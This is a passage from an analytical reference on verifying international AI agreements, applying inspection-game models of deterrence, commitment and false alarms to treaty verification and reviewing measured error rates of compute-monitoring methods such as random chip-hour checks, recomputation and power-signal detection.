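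With Gan's payoffs, a clean report must be at most 68% as likely for a cheater as for an honest party to deter cheating. The limit is 30% if *T* is 6 and 8% if *T* is 20. Either of two yes-or-no indicators from O'Neill's paper can serve as a test. The first flags 30% of cheaters and 20% of honest parties, so a clean report is 88% as likely for a cheater as for an honest party, which is too high to deter anyone with these payoffs. Accusing some parties at random as well does not help, because it reduces clean reports for cheaters and honest parties in the same proportion. The second indicator flags 76% of cheaters and 10% of honest parties. Its ratio is 27%, so it would deter a party whose *T* is 6 but not one whose *T* is 20.

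Untraceable cheating can make this limit impossible to meet. If one secret project in ten leaves no trace, and a government can't tell beforehand whether its own will be among them, a cheater's clean report is at least 10% as likely as an honest party's, whatever threshold the inspectors choose. For a *T* of 20, the limit is 8%, so no threshold makes the system adequate. A government that knows how to run an untraceable project is even harder to deter.

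### The strictest threshold that still deters

Usually many thresholds for making an accusation would deter cheating, so the inspector has to choose one. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) uses the example of a seismic monitor under a treaty that limits the size of nuclear tests. If a measured explosion is larger than the monitor's threshold, the inspecting country challenges the other.

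As long as the inspected country complies, every challenge is a mistake, so the inspecting country wants as few as possible. It should therefore set the evidence threshold as high as it can without leading the other country to cheat. On the graph, this threshold is where the curve meets the deterrence line. Weissenberger assumes that the inspecting country announces the threshold and must keep to it. The next section covers whether it would actually do so.

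Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reaches the same rule. In his model, an inspector who can credibly announce a false-alarm probability does best with the lowest one that deters violations. The inspected state is then indifferent between complying and violating, but it complies. An agreement may involve many inspections over a year. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that if neither side cares when an alarm comes, only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation matter. An inspector could then wait until the end of the year and consider all the evidence before accusing anyone. With AI, timing does matter, because a late alarm may leave no time to respond.

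The best threshold is just below the level at which the partner would start to cheat. In the example with a shift of 2 and Gan's payoffs, it is a score of 2.46, which gives a *q* of 0.7% and a *p* of 32%. The inspecting country then expects a payoff of 2.49 from the agreement. If it demands slightly more evidence, the partner cheats and the expected payoff drops to 0.73. Weissenberger notes that such small errors can cause large losses and that some caution seems natural.

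Lowering the threshold from 2.46 to 2 raises the false alarm rate to 2.3% and reduces the inspecting country's payoff by only about 0.02. It also deters any partner whose *T* is below about 3.9, compared with 3.2 at the higher threshold. Since no inspector knows the other side's payoffs to one decimal place, a treaty designer should choose the lower threshold.

### How clear the evidence has to be

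The size of the shift measures how clearly the evidence separates cheaters from honest parties. A randomly chosen cheater scores higher than a randomly chosen honest party 76% of the time if the shift is 1, 92% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 3. For each shift, the table shows the lowest false-alarm probability at which cheating is deterred and the resulting detection probability. As before, *C* is 2.5 and *R* is 1.0.

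| Payoff from undetected cheating (*T*) | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | *q* 10%, *p* 39% | *q* 0.7%, *p* 32% | *q* 0.03%, *p* 32% |
| 6 | *q* 53%, *p* 86% | *q* 8%, *p* 72% | *q* 0.7%, *p* 70% |
| 20 | *q* 95%, *p* 99.6% | *q* 36%, *p* 95% | *q* 6%, *p* 93% |

When the gain from cheating is modest, evidence of middling quality is enough to deter it. A shift of 2 does so with fewer than one false alarm in a hundred, and that is only slightly better than the lie detector in the National Research Council's example, which has a shift of about 1.8.

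A large prize changes this. When *T* is 20, a shift of 2 deters cheating only if inspectors accuse 36% of honest parties. If both countries comply and errors are independent, the agreement has a 41% chance of surviving a single inspection period. Inspectors would have to set their threshold at a score of 0.36, which is 3.6 times as likely to come from an honest party as from a cheater. They would accuse parties on evidence that points towards innocence so that hardly any cheater gets a clean report.

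With a shift of 1, the rule amounts to accusing nearly everyone. When the evidence is normally distributed, some threshold always deters cheating, because a low enough threshold leaves almost no cheater with a clean report. Requiring only that the curve rise above the line is therefore a weak standard. Designers should reject a system whose curve does so only at false-alarm rates the agreement could not survive.

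Making false alarms less harmful would also help. The line passes through (1, 1) only because true and false accusations both end the agreement here, whereas Avenhaus assumes that a false accusation harms the accused less. Suppose an honest party could clear itself, losing 0.5 in the process, and a cheater never could. With a *T* of 20 and a shift of 2, the lowest *q* that deters cheating would fall only from 36% to 30%. But an honest party's expected payoff from the agreement would be 2.35, compared with 1.96 if every false alarm restarted the race.

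The normal curves are an illustration, and the shifts of 2 and 3 are not estimates for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, says that how large a data centre a state could hide depends on what intelligence agencies achieve by combining methods, which is hard to estimate from public information.

### Violators, compliers and deterrables

In the models so far, the inspecting country knows its partner's payoffs. Weissenberger's main contribution was to drop this assumption and let the partner be one of three types, each with a given probability.

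A deterrable partner would cheat if it could get away with it, but complies if inspections are good enough. Its line crosses the identification curve. A violator cheats whatever the threshold, either because it prefers an open race to mutual restraint or because its prize is so large that its line lies above the whole curve. A complier has no wish to cheat even when unmonitored. Its line lies below the diagonal, so any inspection is enough. A government that accepted Katzke and Futerman's argument for a trust dilemma, in which *T* is smaller than *C*, would be a complier.

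If a partner will violate or comply regardless of the threshold for accusation, the verifier should follow the Bayesian rule, which combines the evidence with the prior and favors accusing if that has the higher expected payoff. Committing to a threshold chosen to deter violations is worthwhile only if the partner is likely enough to be deterrable.

With Gan's payoffs and a shift of 2, deterrence causes so few false alarms that it beats trusting the partner if there is more than about a 0.5% chance that the partner is deterrable, assuming it is otherwise a complier. If a deterrable partner's *T* is 20, deterrence requires a 36% false alarm rate and is the best policy only when that chance is above about 30%. At a 5% chance that the partner is deterrable, the deterrent threshold is worth 1.96 to the inspecting country, and the Bayesian rule about 2.41.

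In that last case, not inspecting at all would be worth 2.405, almost exactly as much as the Bayesian rule. Weissenberger found the same pattern, in which the difference between inspecting lightly and not inspecting shrinks as the partner becomes more trustworthy. He showed that when there are no violators, doing without verification is strictly best only if the probability that the partner is deterrable is low enough and an alarm does nothing to reduce the harm from a violation. An AI agreement could meet the second condition if a breakout were always discovered too late for a response. Gan's payoffs do not meet it, because a country that discovers cheating in time gets 1.0 instead of 0.6.

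If the other side may be a violator, however, the country should sometimes accuse on weaker evidence than deterrence requires, because it expects to catch real cheats. In the example with Gan's payoffs and a shift of 2, this applies once the chance of a violator passes about 17%. If a violator is nearly certain, the best policy in Weissenberger's model is to challenge everything, which he treats as the same as having no treaty.

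Weissenberger wrote in January 1991, when American opinion of the Soviet Union was changing quickly. Some former advocates of strict verification had begun to argue that formal treaties with elaborate inspections were no longer worth the trouble. In his model, that conclusion follows if it had become more likely that the Soviet Union had no wish to cheat. He offered the model partly as a way to weigh how permanent the "new" Soviet Union was. Governments that agree to restrain AI would face a similar question about each other, with less time to correct a mistake. If the prize looks large and the evidence is only fairly clear, they would need to be at least 70% sure the other side has no wish to cheat before relaxing the threshold.

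## Whether the inspector will act as announced

The last section assumed that an inspecting country would announce how much evidence it required to make an accusation and then keep to that standard, but nothing so far binds it to do so. Inspections cost money and use up goodwill, and an accusation ends an agreement that the inspecting country also values. Once its partner complies, the inspecting country is therefore better off inspecting less often and letting doubtful evidence pass. A partner that expects this has less reason to comply.

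### The two-by-two inspection game

The simplest version of the problem concerns only the promise to inspect. An inspection always shows correctly whether the inspected party is cheating, and an inspector who does not inspect learns nothing in time. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect and the inspected party decides whether to cheat, and neither knows the other's choice. The payoffs are Gan's, except that each inspection reduces the inspector's payoff by 0.04, a fifth of the amount by which pausing reduces a country's payoff in Gan's example. The 0.04 is an assumption made for this reference, and the calculations below that use Gan's payoffs were also done for it.

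| | The inspected party complies | The inspected party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **The inspector inspects** | Inspector 2.46, inspected party 2.5 | Inspector 0.96, inspected party 1.0 |
| **The inspector stays away** | Inspector 2.5, inspected party 2.5 | Inspector 0.6, inspected party 3.2 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the party always complies, and the inspector could save 0.04 by not inspecting. If the inspector never inspects, the party cheats, and the inspector could gain 0.36 by inspecting. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

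A perfect inspection makes the detection probability equal to the inspection rate, so the inspected party is indifferent when the inspector inspects at the deterrence threshold, (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), or about 32%. Let *y* be the probability of cheating and *e* the cost of an inspection. Inspecting improves the inspector's result by *R* − *S* if the party is cheating and by nothing if it is not, so the inspector is indifferent when

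*y* = *e*/(*R* − *S*) = 0.04/0.4, or 10%.

The inspected party's payoffs determine how often the inspector inspects, and the inspector's payoffs determine how often the inspected party cheats. With these numbers, the inspected party attempts a breakout in one period in ten, and 68% of attempts succeed.

Avenhaus solved the same game for ticket inspectors in Munich. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so the fines exactly pay for the checks. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the actual checking rate was close to the formula, and blamed the shortfall partly on checks that were not really random, because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked. An inspection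 rate deters cheating only if the inspected party cannot tell when it will be inspected.

### Heavier penalties and better instruments

By the formula for *y*, sanctions leave the cheating rate at 10%, because the penalty does not change what the inspector gains by inspecting. Sanctions still lower the inspection rate needed to deter cheating, to 22% if an exposed cheater ends up with 0 and to 5% if it ends up with −10. A heavier penalty makes cheating less tempting, so the inspector inspects less, until cheating is as tempting as before. If cheating fell below 10%, inspections would no longer be worth their cost and the inspector would stop.

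Successful breakouts would then become more common as penalties rise, from 6.8% of periods with no sanctions to 7.8% if a caught cheater's payoff is 0 and 9.5% if it is −10. Cheating also becomes more common if sanctions hurt the country imposing them. If they reduce the inspector's own payoff by 0.2, catching a cheat is worth half as much to it and the cheating rate doubles to 20%.

Few people reason this far ahead, and experiments have tested how much of the result still holds. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a test in Leipzig in which 196 people played for money over 30 rounds. Half were potential thieves, who could take money from one another. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and earned 10 for exposing a theft.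 A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, the heavier fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

| | Predicted | Observed, light fine first | Observed, heavy fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, light fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, heavy fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |
| Thefts, light fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
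| Thefts, heavy fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the rounds. The heavier fine reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts, and it also reduced theft. Inspectors kept checking more often than they needed to, so theft became unprofitable for many players. Rauhut and Junker could reproduce the pattern in simulations if random noise had roughly half the weight in each decision. They conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Rauhut (2009) adds in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that players learn only slowly in inspection situations.

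Experimental evidence fits the other half of the theory somewhat better. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors stronger incentives to inspect in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the formula for *y* implies, but inspections rose, although in equilibrium they should not have changed.

The players in these experiments had small stakes and played 15 rounds at each level of fine. Governments have analysts to think through the other side's incentives, but fewer rounds to learn from. The experiments are a reason to expect that penalties deter to some extent, but a poor basis for expecting inspectors to keep inspecting out of habit when the budget is under review.

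The prediction also changes if the inspector collects the fine. In the Munich model, a higher fine makes each check more profitable, so fare dodging falls. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports that standard theory predicts fines for violators will deter violations and bonuses for compliant people will encourage them. Fines did deter violations in its experiment. A bonus encourages violations if the inspector has to pay it, because inspecting an honest party then becomes more expensive. An agreement that rewarded clean inspections, for example with extra chips, could have this effect if the inspecting country supplied the reward.

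Better instruments also reduce inspections. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) proves this as one of several such "paradoxes of information". Suppose that in the running example an inspection exposes a cheater with probability *d* instead of always. The inspection rate must then be 32% divided by *d*, and the cheating rate is 10% divided by *d*. An instrument that works half the time requires inspections in 64% of periods and leaves cheating at 20%, compared with 32% and 10% for a perfect one. If *d* is below 32%, even constant inspection cannot deter cheating. A fall in inspections after an upgrade is therefore not evidence that the inspector has lost interest.

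Since *y* depends on the inspector's payoffs, cheating is rarer when the inspector has more to lose. If a country's *S* is −10 instead of 0.6, exposing a cheat is worth 11 to it and the cheating rate drops to 0.4%. Such a country will keep inspecting even after years of finding nothing.

### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

The inspector can remove the remaining cheating by committing to an inspection rate. If it announces a 33% rate and cannot go back on it, the inspected party expects 2.47 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so it complies in every period. The inspector's payoff rises from 2.31 to about 2.49. The inspected party gets 2.5 with or without the commitment, so it has no reason to oppose the arrangement.

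Michael Maschler worked this out for test-ban inspections in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the general version, in which the inspector is a "leader" who commits to a random schedule and the inspected party responds. At a rate of exactly 31.8%, the party does equally well by complying or violating. Von Stengel shows that it must comply in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector could get full compliance by announcing a very slightly higher rate. A real inspector would set the rate further above 31.8%.

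Only the inspector can lead in this way, because the inspected party has a legal duty to comply and can hardly announce that it will cheat one time in ten. Partly for this reason, *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

The inspector always has a reason to break its commitment. If the announcement deters cheating, each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.04 and finds a party that is complying. This reason would remain even if inspections were free, because false alarms also lower the inspector's payoff. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, full compliance is an equilibrium only if the inspector has credibly announced its procedure. Checking a party that always complies can produce only false alarms, so an uncommitted inspector would stop checking, and the party would then start to cheat.

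Von Stengel describes the commitment as a roulette wheel, or any other random device whose odds both sides can verify, that decides in each period whether an inspection takes place. An AI treaty could use a public draw to select the data centres and the dates. If the inspecting government then skipped a visit, it would be breaking the treaty and its partner would see this. A commitment to inspect is therefore fairly easy to design for visits, but harder for intelligence work, where the inspected party cannot see whether anyone is looking.

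### A few inspections over many periods

Treaties often fix a number of inspections instead of a rate. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation asked how an inspector should spread a few inspections over many periods when the inspected party can count the inspections.

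In Dresher's game the inspected party cheats at most once. The inspector gets −1 if the violation succeeds, 1 if an inspection exposes it and 0 if there is no violation. The inspected party's payoff is the negative of the inspector's. The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection.

- If the inspector inspects in the first period and the party complies, no inspection is left for the second. The party cheats then, and the inspector gets −1.
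- If the inspector inspects first and the party cheats first, the inspector gets 1.
- If the inspector waits and the party complies, an inspection is certain in the second period. The party complies again, and the inspector gets 0.
- If the inspector waits and the party cheats first, the inspector gets −1.

If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability *x*, its expected payoff is −*x* when the party complies in that period and *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1, when the party cheats. The two are equal when *x* is 1/3, so the value of the game to the inspector is −1/3. The party also cheats in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspector usually waits because an unused inspection still deters later cheating.

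Longer games build on shorter ones. Write *v*(*n*, *m*) for the value with *n* periods and *m* inspections left. With no inspections the value is −1, and with an inspection for every period it is 0. In all other cases

*v*(*n*, *m*) = [*v*(*n* − 1, *m*) + *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)] / [2 + *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) − *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)].

Dresher also found a direct formula, in which "*n* choose *m*" is the number of ways to pick *m* periods out of *n*:

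*v*(*n*, *m*) = −(*n* − 1 choose *m*) / [(*n* choose 0) + (*n* choose 1) + … + (*n* choose *m*)].

If a test could take place in any of the year's twelve months, the game's value is −0.55 with three inspections and −0.10 with seven. So the dispute of the early 1960s was over a large difference, at least in a model where inspections never err and the inspector has no seismic data to help decide when to inspect.

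Von Stengel extends the game to a party that may cheat several times, with a different reward for each success. His example is the theft of nuclear material, where the last theft may be the most valuable because it completes a bomb. A secret training run done in instalments would have the same structure. He proves that the best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations the party plans or has already got away with, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. With one inspection and three periods, the inspector should inspect first with probability 1/4 whether the party plans one violation or two. The inspector can therefore follow the schedule without knowing what happened in the periods it did not inspect.

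Commitment helps here too, but only while inspections remain. In the game with two periods, suppose that exposing a violation also gives the inspector a negative payoff, −0.5, since it means that deterrence has failed. An uncommitted inspector faces a violation 78% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.67. An inspector who commits to inspecting in the first period with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of −0.33 and faces a violation 33% of the time, because the party complies until it has seen the only inspection and then cheats.

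A fixed quota that the inspected party can count therefore leaves the end of the year unprotected. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency, with a public random draw. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes visits, which the inspected party observes and can react to, from remote surveillance, which it may not notice. If data centres were monitored remotely, nobody in the building could tell when the inspectors had used up their effort.

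### Whether the inspector will accuse

An inspector may carry out the promised inspections but still fail to make the promised accusations. O'Neill doubts that a government can commit itself to accusing whenever the evidence passes a set threshold, because it would sometimes have to accuse a partner it believes to be innocent, when it would rather keep quiet and preserve the treaty. Unless someone can identify a political mechanism that would force the accusation, O'Neill thinks it safer to assume that the government will decide whether to accuse after seeing the evidence.

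His model has an observer and an inspected party. The observer gets 1 if the agreement continues with an honest partner, 0 if it accuses, rightly or wrongly, and −1 if it misses a violation. It therefore accuses if it thinks cheating is more likely than not. The inspected party gets 0 for complying and −1 if it cheats and the observer accuses it. Its gain from undetected cheating is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the inspected party knows that value.

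The observer relies on an indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent". O'Neill compares the two indicators from the last section. The original reads "guilty" for 30% of cheaters and 20% of honest parties, and the improved one does so for 76% of cheaters and 10% of honest parties.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the party cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Observer's belief in cheating after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
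| Share of "guilty" readings that lead to an accusation | 100% | 62% |

The improved indicator cuts cheating by more than three quarters. But when it reads "guilty", the observer is less sure that a violation occurred than with the old indicator, and accuses less often.

Bayes' rule explains the lower belief. A "guilty" reading multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5 with the original indicator and by 7.6 with the improved one. But the improvement also lowers the odds of cheating before the reading, from better than even to about 1 in 8, because the inspected party knows about it and is less willing to cheat.

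The belief ends up at exactly 50% because each side responds to the other. If the observer accused on every "guilty" reading of the improved indicator, nobody would cheat, because no party would gain enough from cheating to risk a 76% chance of exposure. But then every "guilty" reading would be a false alarm, and the observer would not want to accuse. If it never accused, everyone would cheat, and it would want to accuse. Cheating therefore settles at the rate where a "guilty" reading leaves the observer indifferent between accusing and not accusing, which with these payoffs means a belief of 50%.

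The observer is still much better off. From the payoffs that O'Neill assumes, its expected result rises from 0, no better than ending the agreement, to about 0.77. (His table gives 0.73 and 0.89, which do not follow from those payoffs.)

The observer would need to accuse only slightly more often to deter all cheating. It accuses on 62% of "guilty" readings, and if it could bind itself to accuse on 66%, a cheater's chance of exposure would reach one half and no party would cheat. It cannot sustain that rate without a commitment, because with no party cheating it would know that every accusation was false.

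O'Neill also gives an example where a better indicator increases cheating. The original indicator flags 44% of cheaters and 20% of honest parties. The improved one flags 46% and 10%, yet cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. His figures imply that the observer considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a false accusation, and therefore accuses whenever the odds of cheating are above 1 to 10.

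An observer this nervous accuses on every "guilty" reading and also on a few "innocent" ones, so cheating settles at the rate that leaves the observer indifferent between accusing and not accusing after an "innocent" reading. With the original indicator, a cheater is 70% as likely as an honest party to produce an "innocent" reading, which puts the odds of cheating at 1 to 7. With the improved one, a cheater is only 60% as likely to do so. An "innocent" reading is then more reassuring, and the odds of cheating rise to 1 to 6. But the share of honest parties falsely accused falls from 24% to 10%. O'Neill finds that both sides would prefer the improved indicator, so a rise in cheating does not by itself show that a change in verification was a mistake.

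O'Neill finds that making cheating more expensive reduces it and leads the observer to demand more evidence, for every identification curve that meets the model's assumptions. Controls on chip sales that made a secret data centre more expensive to build would therefore tend to increase the evidence needed before accusing anyone of having one.

O'Neill was arguing against a position that American officials took in the 1980s. Eugene Rostow, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1981 that the United States would seek provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely, and a presidential commission later asked for evidence clear enough to let the government decide on a response. O'Neill replies that verification exists to deter violations and avoid false alarms, and need not make the government's decisions easy. His reply is sound, but his equilibrium also gives the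 officials' worry some support, since the remaining 12% of cheating exists only because the observer is unwilling to accuse slightly more often.

### Breaking an AI agreement on a doubtful reading

The same reasoning applies to the running example, with free evidence that follows the bell curves of the last section and a shift of 2. As calculated there, the inspecting country gains from accusing only if the probability of cheating is above 79%, and the partner is indifferent at a threshold score of 2.46. A score of 2.46 multiplies the odds of cheating by about 19, so it raises the country's belief to 79% only if the partner cheats 17% of the time, which it does in equilibrium. The agreement is then worth 2.19 to the inspecting country, compared with 2.49 if it could commit to the threshold.

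The next table gives the partner's cheating rate without commitment for different prizes and two values of *S*, the payoff from being left behind. *C* is 2.5 and *R* is 1.0 throughout.

| Partner's payoff from undetected cheating (*T*) | Being left behind is slightly worse than a race (*S* = 0.6) | Being left behind is a disaster (*S* = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 63% | 6% |
| 20 | 93% | 33% |

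When the prize is 20, a country that can commit might announce that it will accuse even on evidence that points towards innocence, and accept the false alarms. A country that can't commit will make those accusations only if it already believes that its partner is almost certainly cheating, so in equilibrium the partner almost certainly is. With an *S* of 0.6, the agreement is then worth about 1.05, hardly more than the 1.0 from an open race.

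Fear of being left behind can partly replace commitment. A country with an *S* of −10 gains by accusing once it thinks the probability of cheating is above 12%, and its partner can work this out. A government that only slightly prefers a race to being left behind is the weakest enforcer. In Gan's example, an accusation raises the risk of catastrophe from 20%, when one country races, to 40%, when both do. A government that takes this risk seriously has a good reason to ask for another round of analysis before accusing, and its partner knows this.

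The danger that motivates an agreement can also make it harder to enforce. The more dangerous an open race looks, the more the parties want a pause, and the less willing they are to end it over a doubtful reading from one data centre. If the danger also makes breaking out alone unattractive, a party gains less by cheating and little enforcement is necessary. The problem is worst when the inspected party sees a large gain from breaking out and the inspector sees mostly the danger of a race.

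Nothing in these models forces a government to end an agreement with a partner it thinks is probably innocent, and a clause requiring it to do so would be hard to believe. A promise of a smaller response would be more credible. Suppose that a score above the threshold led to a further inspection that always established the truth, and that this inspection lowered each side's payoff by 0.1 when the partner was honest. The inspecting country would order it once the probability of cheating passed 20%, compared with 79% for ending the agreement. With a *T* of 3.2 and an *S* of 0.6, the partner's cheating rate would fall from 17% to about 1%. Most of this reduction depends on the further inspection being conclusive, which requires that inspectors who reach a data centre can still find out what its chips were computing.

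## What inspections of AI can detect, and how often they would err

Researchers have measured how often some inspections of AI err, but there are only educated guesses for others, including the search for hidden data centres. The measurements come from laboratory tests, several of them on a single chip, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what an inspector would achieve against a government.

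Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspector's work into four tasks. At a party's declared data centres, inspectors would check that its AI models and their outputs came from the computations it reported, that those models comply with the rules, and that the data centres ran no other computations. Elsewhere, they would look for data centres and large collections of chips that the party did not declare.

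Few of the tools for these tasks are ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A closed data centre is fairly easy to check because any heavy use of electricity is suspicious. A data centre that keeps serving users is harder to check.

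### Random checks at declared data centres

Inspectors can't examine everything that 100,000 chips compute in a year, but they can pick a few pieces of work at random. Suppose a share *f* of the work breaks the rules, and a check always recognises a violation when it lands on one. A single check misses with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the detection probability is

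*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the work violates the agreement, 39 checks give a 32% chance of detection, which is the deterrence threshold with Gan's payoffs. About 300 checks give a 95% chance. These figures, and all calculations below without a cited source, are this reference's own. The table shows how many checks would deter cheating for the three prizes used in earlier sections, assuming no false alarms.

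| Share of work in violation | *T* = 3.2 (needs 32%) | *T* = 6 (needs 70%) | *T* = 20 (needs 92%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 12 | 25 |
| 1% | 39 | 120 | 253 |
| 0.1% | 383 | 1,204 | 2,538 |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so thirty-nine checks work as well among a million chips as among ten thousand if the share of chips in violation is the same.

The best unit to sample is probably the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the rate assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 H100-hours, whether it uses 32 chips for a year or about 11,600 for a day. That is 0.03% of a year's work at a site with 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would need to check about 1,200 random chip-hours a year for a 32% chance of catching the run, and about 9,500, or roughly 0.001% of the site's annual total, for a 95% chance.

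So the number of checks is manageable, but it is harder to reconstruct any chip-hour the inspectors pick, perhaps months later, and judge it correctly. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they check, they need about twice as many checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose each check wrongly flags permitted work 0.6% of the time, as in one of the laboratory tests below. An honest party then has a 21% chance of at least one false flag in 39 checks, and a 78% chance in 253. Checking every flagged item a second time would cut the 78% to about 1%, but only if the second check errs independently of the first.

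Nuclear inspectors have planned their work this way for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has designed its sampling around detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, which it calls high, medium and low. If 1% of items are in violation, reaching those probabilities takes 230, 69 and 23 checks respectively. A 20% chance of detection would not deter a party with Gan's payoffs.

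The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to AI in 2023. In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Inspectors would then check whether the snapshots from a random sample of chips fitted the training runs the chips' owner had reported.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design that does not modify the chips. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would record a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, for everything that passes in or out. The operator would keep the data. An inspector could later pick any item, and a secure facility would compare the data with the hash and repeat the computation. The device would make it hard to get the results of undisclosed work out of the building, but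 would not directly prevent the work. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They have published only a design, so it has no error rates yet.

### Error rates when inspectors repeat the work

Repeating a computation is not a conclusive test, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, software and workload. In one test, a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off.

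In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues cited that test and reduced the problem by giving the original run and the repeat the same random numbers. More than 98% of tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time) then matched. Where a token differed, they measured how close the repeat had come to choosing the original token, and averaged the result over many tokens.

They then compared honest outputs with outputs from a compressed version of the declared model, which is cheaper to run. With 300 tokens (about 200 words), a randomly chosen output from the compressed model looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one over 99.9% of the time. This corresponds to a shift of about 4.4 standard deviations on the bell curves used earlier. Evidence that clear would deter a party with a *T* of 20 at a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

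The result was weaker when honest operators used different hardware. For one of the two models examined most closely, honest outputs came from two generations of Nvidia chip, and the smallest departure from the declared settings was hard to tell from ordinary variation. When both sides used the same chips, the test worked about as well as it did for the other model. An agreement that lets each country use its own chips would therefore need honest test data from all of those chips.

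A successful repeat shows that a chip did the work its owner declared, but not what the chip did for the rest of the day. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", which would also cover that time. The operator keeps a register of all its work, inspectors verify entries, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, partly because inspectors must repeat the work in a place that both sides trust.

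Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every workload and publish the share of computing they spend on making models more capable. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. The 6% is a judgement, since no company has gone through such an audit.

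A measurement with an error of six percentage points would still let an outsider tell 20% from 66%. It would be too imprecise to enforce the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, because 6% of a year's computing by 100,000 H100s is about 190 times that ceiling. Rules about how a company divides its computing can therefore work with much larger measurement errors than a cap on any single training run.

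### Error rates when inspectors watch the chips

Inspectors could also look for physical traces of forbidden work while it runs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip, making 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that learned from these recordings distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not among its examples. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors on 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, and reached 98% accuracy.

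As in the lie-detector example, most alarms can be false when violations are rare. If the 97% applied equally to permitted and forbidden work, and 1% of all work were forbidden training, only about a quarter of the flagged recordings would be real violations. Detection rates also fall when the operator tries to disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection in the test with chip sensors dropped to 43% against the hardest disguise. In Gargiulo and Kulp's test, detection dropped to 48%, and an additional check restored it to at least 98%.

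Kimpson tried a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. The program learned only what permitted work looks like, namely answering users and idling, and flagged anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 chip and divided the recordings into five-second windows. The program wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the chip was answering users and 0.1% when it was idle. It raised an alarm only if it flagged three of five consecutive windows. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

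These are the best published error rates for this kind of check, but they come from one day of testing with one chip and one small model. Because the test produced only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 350 hours to one in less than two hours. If each chip at a site with 100,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

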